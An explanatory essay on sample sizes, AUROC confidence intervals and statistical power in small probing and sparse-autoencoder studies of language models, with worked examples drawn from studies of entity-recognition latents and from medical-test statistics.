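# Sample Size and Confidence Intervals in Small Probing Studies of Language Models

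## What a probing study measures, and what its examples are used for

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token (a word or a piece of a word) is called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each list has 2,304 numbers. A probing study tests whether these numbers contain information about some property of the input. Researchers gather examples of two kinds, such as film titles that the model can answer questions about and titles that it cannot, run them through the model, and look for a rule that distinguishes the two groups of activations.

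Many of these studies are small. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared 50 questions about invented entities with 50 about real ones (entities are named things such as players, films, cities or songs). In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied a family of Polish language models with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains. Both studies reported perfect or nearly perfect separation. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of examples and how the researchers used them. The same entities can be used to build a classifier, to pick the best of many classifiers, or to grade one.

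### Probes and latents

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the products to give each example a score. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score is how far the example lies along it. The simplest way to get the weights is to average the activations of each class and subtract one average from the other. Logistic regression instead adjusts the weights so that the scores predict the labels as well as possible.

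Galeone and colleagues did both on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. For the logistic regression, they held out one example, fitted the probe on the other 99, tested it on the one held out, and repeated this for all 100. From layer 5 onward, the separation was perfect. Testing on held-out examples is essential because a probe with 2,304 weights can almost always separate 100 points, even with random labels, so its score on its training points is uninformative.

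A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds its directions without labelled examples. It is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct the language model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the nonzero values. Each position in the list is an SAE latent, also called a feature, and a latent "fires" on an input when its value is above zero. In the SAE that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes, an activation of 2,048 numbers becomes 50 active latents out of 32,768. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. This view is useful for counting examples. Training on ordinary text fixes each latent's direction, so researchers use labelled entities to find which of the many thousand latents, if any,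 corresponds to the property of interest.

### AUROC, worked by hand

The usual grade for a probe or latent is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Suppose a probe for known entities gives three known names the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unknown names the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

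| | Unknown, 0.6 | Unknown, 0.3 | Unknown, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 0.9 | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| Known, 0.7 | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| Known, 0.4 | wrong order | correct order | correct order |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. Computing it does not require a cut-off.

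The example also shows how much the AUROC can depend on a single score. If the lowest-scoring known name had scored 0.1 instead of 0.4, the AUROC would have been 6/9, or 0.67. With n examples per class, each example is in n of the n² pairs, so changing one score can move the AUROC by up to 1/n, which is 0.33 with three per class and 0.02 with fifty. With three per class, a score unrelated to the label puts all nine pairs in the correct order by chance one time in twenty.

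### Standard error, interval and power

Someone who drew six other names would get a different AUROC. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value across repeated samples. In an audit of published features, *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) drew two separate samples of 400 questions about unknown entities from the same pool and put them to the same model with the same settings. The model declined to answer 33.0% of the questions in one sample and 37.0% in the other. For a share p measured on n examples, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which at 35% and 400 questions is 2.4 percentage points, so a gap of four points between two samples is unremarkable. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 4.8 points. Halving it takes four times as many examples. The standard error of an AUROC has a more complicated formula but shrinks with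 sample size in much the same way.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. In simple cases it extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a result of 35% on 400 questions gives an interval of roughly 30% to 40%. When the sample is small, a method that relies on an approximation can produce intervals that contain the true value more or less often than 95% of the time.

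Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Suppose a latent's true firing rate is 70% on known entities and 50% on unknown ones. With 50 entities per class, a standard test at the 5% level detects that difference only a little more than half the time. With 100 per class it detects the difference more than 80% of the time, and with 200 it almost always does. A small study that finds no difference may have had too little power to detect one.

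### Known and unknown entities: a study in full

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied why a language model sometimes declines a question about an unfamiliar name and sometimes makes up an answer. They suspected that the model first detects whether it can recall anything about the name. They looked for a signal of this in Gemma 2 2B and 9B using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. They later repeated the main steps on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

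Their entities came from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The appendix lists 34,734 of them:

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes the model had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Movies | 10,895 | director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | country, population, elevation, coordinates |
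| Songs | 8,448 | artist, album, publication year, genre |

The labels came from the model's own answers. Ferrando and colleagues prompted it to complete sentences about each entity's attributes and compared the completions with Wikidata by approximate string matching. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledged that some labels would be wrong, since a model can guess an attribute of an unfamiliar name, or know a player well and still miss the three listed attributes. The threshold for "known" is also looser for movies, which have six attributes, than for players, which have three. Discarding the entities in between makes the two classes more distinct than they would be in a random sample, so a high score on this dataset applies to entities at the two extremes.

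The study splits the entities into 50% for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. The training half therefore contains at most about 3,700 players and 5,400 movies, and fewer if any were discarded. The appendix table counts entities by type but does not divide them into known and unknown. This omission matters to anyone who wants to calculate a confidence interval for the results, because the size of the smaller class largely determines the precision.

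Next they recorded the activation at the last token of each name and checked which latents fired. A latent's separation score is the share of known entities it fires on minus the share of unknown entities it fires on. For latents that mark unknown entities, the subtraction is reversed. A latent that fires on 80% of known names and 20% of unknown ones scores 0.60. If a latent counts only as on or off, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the separation score, here 0.80. This is because a pair of one known and one unknown name is in the correct order when the latent fires only on the known name, and is a tie, which counts as half, when it fires on both or neither. Including the strength of firing, which the separation score ignores, can raise or lower the AUROC.

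The researchers first removed any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since such a latent would not be specific to names. To find latents that work for names in general, they then computed the score separately for each of the four entity types and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. A latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would rank below one with 0.6, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. In Gemma 2 2B, they selected latent 7957 in layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 in layer 15 for unknown ones. The unknown latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and the movie "20 Angry Men", while the known latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

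One check used 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent fired on 53% of them and the known latent on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 76% and 13.4%. Both differences are in the expected direction and much too large to be chance. The 53% for Gemma has a confidence interval of about 47% to 59%, so the unknown latent did not fire on close to half of the new songs. The check included no known songs, so it estimates firing rates for only one class and can't be used to compute a separation score or an AUROC.

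Another check tested whether the latents merely track how predictable a name's tokens are. On general web text, the correlation between latent activity and token probability was close to zero throughout. For the unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B it was 0.009, with a p-value of about one in a trillion. This is the opposite of the small-sample problem, because with enough tokens even a negligible correlation can be statistically significant. The size of an effect and its confidence interval are therefore more informative than the p-value.

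Ferrando and colleagues used steering to test whether the latents influence behaviour. They took 100 questions about unknown entities and added the latent's decoder direction to the chat model's activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the instruction. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself. With the unknown latent, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question. With the known latent, it refused slightly less than usual, and in one example it invented facts about a non-existent player whom it otherwise declined to discuss. They used ten random latents for comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B. In a related test on that model, the researchers measured whether steering with a latent lowered the model's attention to the name more than steering with random latents did. The top-ranked unknown latent passed against 1 random latent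 out of 10, and another from the top three passed against 9, which hints that the top-ranked latent may not have the strongest effect.

The paper's only AUROC comes from a separate analysis and is easy to attribute to the wrong latent. This analysis used the older Gemma 2B chat model and compared correct with incorrect answers, excluding refusals. It left out players because the model refused nearly all questions about them. For each latent, the researchers computed a t-statistic on the training set by dividing the difference between its mean activation on correct and on incorrect answers by the standard error of that difference. They again took each latent's lowest value across entity types and chose the latent for which that value was highest. On the test set, this latent reached an AUROC of 0.732 (reported as 73.2 on a scale of 100), but they gave no confidence interval.

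The t-statistic increases with sample size even when the effect size stays the same. With n examples per class, it equals Cohen's d (the difference between the class means divided by the within-class standard deviation) times √(n/2). A d of 0.5 gives a t of 2.5 with 50 examples per class and 5 with 200. When entity types have different numbers of examples, taking the lowest t across them partly selects for the type with the fewest examples.

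### What later work has done with the latents

Ferrando and colleagues did not report an AUROC for the recognition latents. Che and Li computed AUROCs group by group on 800 entities from the held-out test split, and the means were 0.874 for the known latent and 0.745 for the unknown one. The association therefore held up on entities that were not used to choose the latents, although 0.745 is well below what the phrase "fires almost exclusively on unknown entities" might suggest.

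They also repeated the steering test on 400 questions, and refusals rose from 33.0% to 79.0%, an increase of 46 points with a confidence interval of 40.5 to 51.5. Scoring the same steered answers with the original string-matching rule gave a refusal rate of 92.3%. The 13-point difference comes from the scoring method, so it would remain with more questions and would not show up in a confidence interval.

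Their main finding was that the published steering pushes the unknown latent far above its natural range, to a value near 118. Its highest value on the 400 questions without steering was 31.7. Setting it near the top of that range changed refusals by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. They then copied each latent's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one, using 148 pairs. This reproduced 12% of the natural difference in refusals for the unknown latent and 5% for the known latent, or a net five and two questions out of 148. Both intervals included zero. With so few changed answers, the test has little power to detect small effects, so the latents may still contribute something. There is now much better evidence that they track familiarity than that the model relies on them.

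Other papers use the latents, or the idea behind them, for different purposes. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) used recognition latents to make a model forget a person. They trained the model until the person's name produced the activations of an unknown name. They kept every latent whose separation score passed a threshold, and they took unknown names from a corpus outside the model's training data instead of testing the model's answers, so "unknown" means something somewhat different in their work. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), by some of the original researchers, flags invented entities while a model is writing.

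Galeone and colleagues, working with the same chat model as Che and Li, picked out another latent, in layer 22, that fired on 88% of their 50 invented entities and on none of the 50 real ones. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true firing rate of up to about 7% on real entities. Amplifying the latent up to fiftyfold did not change how often the model refused.

It is less settled whether any latent marks wrong answers rather than unfamiliar names. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a search through all 32,768 latents of its SAE that found only topic, phrasing and formatting cues on the wrong-answer side. The model and the SAE differ from those behind the 0.732, so both results can be right. Brzezinka's data show why the question is hard to study with few entities. Of 42 famous athletes, the four Polish models answered fully correctly on 0, 2, 10 and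 19, from the smallest model to the largest. The researcher chose how many names to test, but the models' answers determined how many fell into each class. Under that strict standard, the AUROC can't be computed for the smallest model, and a single athlete can shift it by as much as 0.5 for the next one.

### Three uses of examples

Probing studies use labelled examples to find a direction, choose among candidates, and measure the result. They often report one sample size for all three uses, and the names of the data splits do not always show which use is meant. Galeone and colleagues needed labelled entities to find their probe's direction. Ferrando and colleagues needed none for that step, and used their "training" half to choose two latents from hundreds of thousands of candidates. That estimate follows from a latent index of 11898, which implies at least that many latents in one layer,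 and from the fact that the search covered every layer. They used the validation tenth for tuning, such as setting the steering strength, and the test set for measurement.

Different factors determine how many examples each job needs. For finding a direction, the number depends on how many weights the probe has and how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. For choosing among candidates, it depends on how many there are and how close the best ones' scores are. Reliably ranking two latents with nearly equal scores may take thousands of entities, while identifying a clear winner takes few. For measuring, it depends on how wide an interval the researcher will accept. The number of candidates does not affect this as long as the test examples were not used to choose among them.

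A researcher with 100 entities per class who follows the 50/10/40 split uses 50 per class to fit probes at each layer, 10 to choose a layer, and 40 to compute the final score. The 10 per class used to choose a layer give 100 pairs, and one unusual entity can move the AUROC by 0.1, so the researcher cannot distinguish a layer at 0.90 from one at 0.85. Using all 100 for every step would overstate the chosen layer's quality, because the layer that scores best has usually had some luck on the examples used to choose it. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and still took the best layer each time, the AUROC reached 0.70 to 0.74 in the top 5% of shuffles.

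The effect of having too few examples also depends on what they are used for. Too few examples for finding a direction produce a poor probe, which a fair test will reveal. Too few test examples produce a wide interval around the probe's score, even if the probe is excellent. Having too few examples for choosing a latent is harder to notice afterwards. A study can measure its chosen latent on thousands of new entities and correctly report a narrow interval, even though a different sample of training entities would have led it to choose a different latent.

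## Theory of the test set: how precisely AUROC is measured

When a researcher scores a fresh set of entities with a trained probe or a chosen latent, the probe or latent is fixed, so the only remaining uncertainty is which entities landed in the test set. Statisticians worked out long ago how much this makes an AUROC vary, mostly to evaluate medical tests. Their formulas require each example to be an independent draw from its class. Several prompts about the same entity do not meet this condition, as a later section discusses.

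### Pairs and examples

The AUROC is based on an older quantity, the Mann-Whitney statistic U, which is the number of positive-negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher, plus half the number of ties. With n1 positive and n0 negative examples there are n1 × n0 pairs, and the AUROC is U divided by that number. Software usually computes U from ranks instead of comparing every pair. In the six-name example of the previous section, sorting the scores from lowest to highest puts the known names at ranks 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 14. The smallest possible total for three names is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so U is 14 − 6 = 8 and the AUROC is 8/9.

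Pairs that share an example are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of pairs. With 100 examples per class there are 10,000 pairs, and one unusual score can affect up to 100 of them. At an AUROC of 0.732, the standard error is about 0.035, eight times larger than the √(0.732 × 0.268 / 10,000), or 0.004, that 10,000 independent pairs would give. At this AUROC, the 10,000 pairs contain about as much information as 157 independent ones.

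*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) illustrates this with medical images. One reader rated CT scans from 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. The scans form 2,958 normal-abnormal pairs, and the ratings gave an AUROC of about 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.03. If the reader instead compared two images side by side and never saw an image twice, the same precision would take about 100 pairs, or 200 images. Using every possible pair therefore gives a more precise estimate than using each of the 109 scans once, but a much less precise one than 2,958 separate comparisons would.

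### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Write A for the true AUROC. The variance of the measured AUROC, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var = [A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n1 × n0)

Q1 is the probability that two randomly drawn positive examples both outscore one randomly drawn negative example. Q2 is the probability that one positive example outscores two negative ones. If the two comparisons were independent, both probabilities would be A², and the second and third terms would be zero. These terms measure how much the comparisons depend on each other. They grow with the class counts, so with more than a few examples they make up nearly all of the variance. When the classes are equal in size, the variance is then roughly a constant divided by n, the number per class, rather than by n².

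Up to this point the formula is exact for scores without ties. The difficulty is that Q1 and Q2 depend on the shape of the two score distributions, which nobody knows before collecting the data. Hanley and McNeil compared several shapes and found that, for a given A, the standard error hardly changed. They recommended the values that follow from exponential distributions, since these are easy to compute and slightly cautious for AUROCs of 0.8 or more:

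Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

For their CT scans, this shortcut gave a standard error of 0.031. Calculating it directly from the ratings gave 0.032, and fitting two bell curves by maximum likelihood gave 0.030.

At A = 0.5, both Q1 and Q2 equal 1/3 and the formula simplifies to

Var = (n1 + n0 + 1) / (12 × n1 × n0)

Standard tests use this variance, called the null variance, to judge whether an AUROC differs from chance. With 100 examples per class, the standard error is 0.041, so a useless probe will usually score between 0.42 and 0.58.

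Now take the AUROC of 0.732 that Ferrando and colleagues reported, without an interval, for a latent that tells correct answers from incorrect ones. Assume for illustration that the test set contained 100 of each. Then:

- A(1 − A) = 0.196 and A² = 0.536
- Q1 = 0.732 / 1.268 = 0.577, so Q1 − A² = 0.041
- Q2 = 1.072 / 1.732 = 0.619, so Q2 − A² = 0.083
- Var = [0.196 + 99 × 0.041 + 99 × 0.083] / 10,000, which is 0.00125 before rounding the inputs

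The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a half-width of 0.069 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.80. With 1,000 examples per class, the interval would shrink to about 0.71 to 0.75. The latent is clearly better than chance with either sample size, but 100 examples per class are too few to tell whether it is a mediocre detector or a fairly good one.

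### Half-widths at common sample sizes

The same calculation gives the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval:

| Examples per class | AUROC 0.75 | AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.096 | ±0.063 |
| 100 | ±0.067 | ±0.044 |
| 200 | ±0.048 | ±0.031 |
| 500 | ±0.030 | ±0.020 |

Higher AUROCs have narrower intervals because scores near 1 have less room to vary. The formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, which is too optimistic. Simulations in the next section show how far to trust such intervals in small samples.

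To plan a study, a researcher can increase n in the formula until the half-width is small enough. At an AUROC of 0.75, a half-width of 0.05 requires about 182 examples per class, and a half-width of 0.02 requires about 1,130. At an AUROC of 0.90, the same half-widths require 79 and about 490.

Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) built *powerROC*, a web tool that does this search for medical prediction models. They recommend a total interval width of at most 0.1, which is a half-width of 0.05. They warn that rules of thumb, such as the common one in medicine of at least 100 examples per class, can give samples that are too small or needlessly large. With 100 per class, their target is met only when the AUROC is about 0.87 or higher. Many probing results are above that, but results on harder and more interesting tasks, such as predicting wrong answers, often are not.

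### When one class is small

Probing datasets are often lopsided because the model's answers decide who belongs to which class. Adding more of the common class is cheap, but it soon stops helping. This table keeps 50 positive examples and an AUROC of 0.75 and adds negatives:

| Negative examples | Half-width, Hanley-McNeil | Half-width, symmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.096 | ±0.096 |
| 100 | ±0.088 | ±0.083 |
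| 200 | ±0.083 | ±0.075 |
| 500 | ±0.080 | ±0.071 |
| 1,000 | ±0.080 | ±0.069 |

With 50 positives, increasing the negatives from 50 to 1,000 narrows the interval by 17% to 28%. Adding 50 positives and 50 negatives instead would reduce the half-width to 0.067, lower than any number in the table, with 200 examples in total rather than 1,050. Extra negatives help less because the study still has only 50 positives, whose scores would differ in another sample.

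The right-hand column needs an explanation because the Hanley-McNeil result depends on which class the researcher calls positive. Exponential distributions are lopsided, so Q1 and Q2 contribute unequally. With 1,000 positives and 50 negatives, the formula gives ±0.057 instead of ±0.080. That can't be right in general, since swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves the AUROC and its uncertainty unchanged. Grolleau and colleagues use a variant by the statistician Robert Newcombe that replaces both n1 − 1 and n0 − 1 with half the total sample size, minus 1, which makes the result the same under either labelling. The two versions agree when the classes are equal in size, so the choice matters only for unbalanced data.

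For the Polish model that answered fully correctly on 10 of Brzezinka's 42 famous athletes, the classes have 10 and 32 examples. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on these examples, its confidence interval would have a half-width of 0.16 or 0.19, depending on which class is labelled positive. The interval would run from a little above chance to about 0.9.

### DeLong's estimate

The exponential assumption is convenient for planning, when there are no scores yet. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) proposed a nonparametric method that estimates the variance from the scores themselves, so the assumption is unnecessary once they exist.

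Each positive example is assigned the share of negative examples it outscores, and each negative example the share of positive examples that outscore it. These shares are sometimes called placement values, and their average in either class is the AUROC. DeLong's variance is the sample variance of the positive examples' placement values divided by n1, plus the sample variance of the negative examples' placement values divided by n0. If all the positive examples outscore about the same share of negatives, the AUROC would barely change with a different sample of positive examples, but if some outscore nearly all the negatives and others hardly any, it depends heavily on which ones the researcher drew.

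In the six-name example, the known names have the values 1, 1 and 2/3, and so do the unknown ones. Each set has a sample variance of 0.037. Dividing each variance by three and adding the results gives 0.025, for a standard error of 0.157. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives 0.153. The DeLong interval runs from 0.58 to 1.20, past the maximum AUROC of 1, which is one sign that three examples per class are too few for this type of interval.

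Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, derives an expression for the variance that is exact at any sample size, even with ties. The expression implies that placement values overstate the variance slightly on average, because each value is estimated from a limited number of examples from the other class. For an AUROC of 0.75 with the exponential shapes, the excess is about 6% at 10 per class and 1% at 50. Grendár also gives a corrected estimator that removes this excess, but the correction barely changes the interval at the sample sizes of most probing studies.

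The shape of the distributions can matter more. If a probe gives known names scores close to zero and unknown names scores spread widely on both sides, a known name outscores an unknown one about half the time. The AUROC is then 0.5, even though the classes are easy to tell apart by looking at the scores. Grendár simulated a case like this 10,000 times with 1,000 examples per class, drawing the classes from normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The AUROC averaged 0.500, with a standard deviation of 0.0155 across samples. The null variance, which assumes identical distributions, gives a standard deviation of 0.0129. In a test based on the null variance, such a probe would differ significantly from chance about 10% of the time instead of 5%. DeLong's estimate avoids this problem in large samples because it measures the spread of each class separately.

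### Intervals from an error rate

Many papers report a probe's accuracy without publishing its scores. In *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, Cortes and Mohri showed how to calculate a confidence interval for the AUROC from only the number of classification errors and the two class counts. They calculate the exact mean and variance of the AUROC over all rankings of the examples compatible with a given number of errors, weighting each ranking equally. Because the error rate is also uncertain, they repeat this for every error count within the error rate's confidence interval and combine the results.

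The method assumes nothing about the shape of the scores, but it gives every ranking equal weight, which is a strong assumption. When the classes are equal in size, the average AUROC across these rankings equals the accuracy, so 70% accuracy gives an expected AUROC of 0.70. If the two classes instead have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, 70% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77. Real probes' errors tend to fall near the cut-off, but in most of the rankings they do not.

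Cortes and Mohri tested the method on six standard datasets. On the diabetes dataset, with 368 test examples and an AUROC of 0.70, it gave a standard deviation of 0.030, while an estimate from the scores gave 0.044. It also gave a lower figure than the score-based estimate on three of the other five datasets. Cortes and Mohri present narrower intervals as an advantage, but a method that underestimates the standard deviation also produces narrower intervals. The comparison is hard to judge because, on those four datasets, the score-based estimate exceeds the largest value theoretically possible at the dataset's AUROC. An interval computed from an error rate is therefore best used only for papers that report nothing else.

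The theoretical maximum variance, A(1 − A) divided by the size of the smaller class, holds for two continuous score distributions of any shape. For an AUROC of 0.732 with 100 per class, it gives a half-width of at most 0.087, compared with 0.069 from Hanley and McNeil. The interval is only 25% wider in this example, which seems acceptable given that it needs no assumption about shape, though Cortes and Mohri dismiss the bound as too loose to be practical. Grendár's simulation comes close to the bound, so score distributions that nearly reach it are possible, though unusual.

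### Telling a weak signal from chance

An interval describes the precision of one estimate. A researcher who suspects a weak signal wants to know beforehand whether the study is likely to detect it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of examples per class is approximately

n = (1.96 × √V0 + 0.84 × √V1)² / (A − 0.5)²

Here V0 is 1/6, which is n times the null variance in a large sample, and V1 is Q1 + Q2 − 2A², which is n times the variance at the true AUROC. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. The last column shows the power of a study with 50 examples per class:

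| True AUROC | Per class for 80% power | Per class for 90% power | Power with 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | about 520 | about 700 | 14% |
| 0.60 | 129 | 172 | 41% |
| 0.65 | 57 | 75 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 31 | 41 | 95% |

Fifty examples per class are enough to detect a strong signal but too few to reliably detect a weak one. Halving the gap between the true AUROC and chance roughly quadruples the number of examples needed, because that number scales with the inverse square of the gap. With 50 examples per class, a measured AUROC must exceed 0.61 to be significant. If the true value is 0.60, any significant result is therefore an overestimate, and repeating the study with new entities will usually give a lower AUROC.

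A test set just large enough for the interval to exclude 0.5 at the expected AUROC gives low power. In an example on the *Sample size* help page of MedCalc, a medical statistics program, a user expects an AUROC of 0.63 and wants the lower end of the interval to be 0.5. The program calculates that this requires 32 examples per class. But if the true AUROC is 0.63, about half of all studies will measure a lower value, and their intervals will include 0.5. By the formula above, 32 examples per class give a power of about 43%, and 80% power would take 76 per class.

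### Two probes on the same examples

Interpretability papers often claim that one probe or layer is better than another. If both scored the same entities, their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together, since an obscure name that confuses one probe will often confuse the other. Part of the sampling error then cancels when the researcher subtracts one AUROC from the other. The standard error of the difference is

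SE(difference) = √(SE1² + SE2² − 2 × r × SE1 × SE2)

where SE1 and SE2 are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples. Dividing the difference by this standard error gives a z-value, and anything beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

Hanley and McNeil introduced this correction in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). They use the correlation between the raw scores to look up r in a table. DeLong's method computes the covariance directly from the placement values, measuring whether entities ranked correctly in many comparisons under one probe are also ranked correctly in many under the other. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* therefore recommends DeLong's method and keeps the older one only for reproducing published analyses.

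The effect on sample size is large. Take two probes with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85:

| Correlation between the AUROCs | Standard error of the difference, 100 per class | Per class for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | about 540 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | about 270 |
| 0.8 | 0.019 | about 110 |

These sample sizes are for a two-sided test. Hanley and McNeil's original table lists 463 for the same two AUROCs with separate samples, mainly because it assumes a one-sided test. With 100 per class, an observed difference of 0.05 is significant only if the correlation is above about 0.63. Two adjacent layers in the same model may well reach that, while a probe and an SAE latent may not. The correlation is easy to measure once the scores are available.

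A common shortcut is to check whether the two separate intervals overlap. With 100 per class, the intervals are 0.74 to 0.86 for the weaker probe and 0.80 to 0.90 for the stronger one. They overlap heavily, yet at a correlation of 0.8 the difference is significant. Cortes and Mohri suggest checking whether one classifier's AUROC lies inside the other's interval, but this too ignores the correlation, as well as the uncertainty of the second AUROC.

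When the correlation is unknown and a small pilot study exists, Grolleau and colleagues estimate power by simulation. Their tool draws many samples of the planned size from the pilot data with replacement, runs DeLong's paired test on each, and reports the share of significant results. This takes the correlation and the shapes of the score distributions from real data, but it also treats the pilot's difference in AUROC as the true one. A pilot with 50 entities per class measures that difference so roughly that the power estimate can be far off, especially if the researcher started the larger study because the pilot looked promising.

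### The 2026 comparison of planning methods

Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, compared two ways of planning a paired study. The Obuchowski-McClish method assumes that the scores in each class follow a bell curve and derives the variance from the fitted means and spreads. The other is the paired Hanley-McNeil method. They used a commercial program called PASS to calculate the number of cases and the equal number of controls that would detect an improvement over an AUROC of 0.80, with 80% power and a two-sided test:

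| Improvement | Correlation between scores | Obuchowski-McClish, discrete ratings | Hanley-McNeil, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 3,709 | 2,807 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 3,018 | 2,092 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 1,899 | 909 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 919 | 693 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 749 | 517 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 474 | 225 |

At an improvement of 0.10, the requirement drops to between 36 and 142 per group. The requirement depends most on the size of the improvement, then on the correlation, which is consistent with the formulas above. In a probing study, showing that one layer beats another by 0.02 takes around a thousand entities per class, even under the best conditions in the table.

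Emir and colleagues also conclude that continuous scores need 24% to 53% fewer participants than discrete ratings. This would matter for SAE latents, which a researcher can treat as continuous or as on or off. But they applied one method to all the discrete cases and the other to all the continuous ones, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the formula. The number of rating categories does not appear in the Obuchowski-McClish formula.

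The gap seems to come from the paper's variance formula, which leaves out the covariance between the two fitted parameters of the bell-curve model. If two tests are identical, the covariance between their AUROCs must equal the variance of either one. But at an AUROC of 0.80, the paper's covariance formula gives 0.092 for identical tests (before division by the number of cases), while its variance formula gives 0.120. The printed formulas reproduce the 3,709 in the first row exactly. Adding the missing term lowers this to about 2,610, below the 2,807 for continuous scores. At a correlation of 0.8, it lowers the figure from 1,899 to about 800, below the 909 for continuous scores. Ratings with few categories do lose some information, but these calculations do not measure how much.

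Two other numbers in the paper's discussion are easy to misread. The figure of 284 participants per group for an improvement of 0.06 includes an allowance for 20% of participants dropping out. Entities do not drop out, so a probing study would need only about 227 per group. In the comparison of 9,274 participants for discrete data with 3,509 for continuous data, the first number covers both groups and the second covers only one.

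### Separation scores and Cohen's d

Some probing studies report other measures than the AUROC. The separation score is a difference between two shares measured on different entities, so the variances of the two shares add up:

SE(separation) = √(p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0)

p1 and p0 are the shares of each class on which the latent fires. For a latent that fires on 80% of 50 known names and 20% of 50 unknown ones, the separation score is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.08, and the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.76. The AUROC of an on-off latent changes half as much as its separation score, so its half-width here is 0.078. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a half-width of 0.087 for the same AUROC of 0.80 because it assumes no tied scores, and an on-off latent produces many.

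The formula is unreliable when a latent always or never fires on one class. The latent from Galeone and colleagues fired on 88% of 50 invented entities and none of 50 real ones. The estimated variance for the real entities is therefore zero, and the standard error of 0.046 comes entirely from the invented ones. The resulting interval, 0.79 to 0.97, leaves out the uncertainty about the firing rate on real entities.

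The uncertainty in Cohen's d has two parts. The difference between the class means has a standard error of σ√(1/n1 + 1/n0) when both classes have the standard deviation σ, and dividing this by σ gives the first part. The second part arises because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same data. Together they give the usual large-sample approximation:

SE(d) = √((n1 + n0)/(n1 × n0) + d²/(2(n1 + n0)))

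At d = 0.5 with 50 per class, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.001, for a standard error of 0.20. The interval extends from 0.1 to 0.9. By the usual labels, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, the effect could be anything from negligible to large. These are the half-widths for both measures:

| Examples per class | Separation score 0.60 (rates of 80% and 20%) | Cohen's d of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
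| 50 | ±0.16 | ±0.40 |
| 100 | ±0.11 | ±0.28 |
| 200 | ±0.08 | ±0.20 |
| 500 | ±0.05 | ±0.13 |

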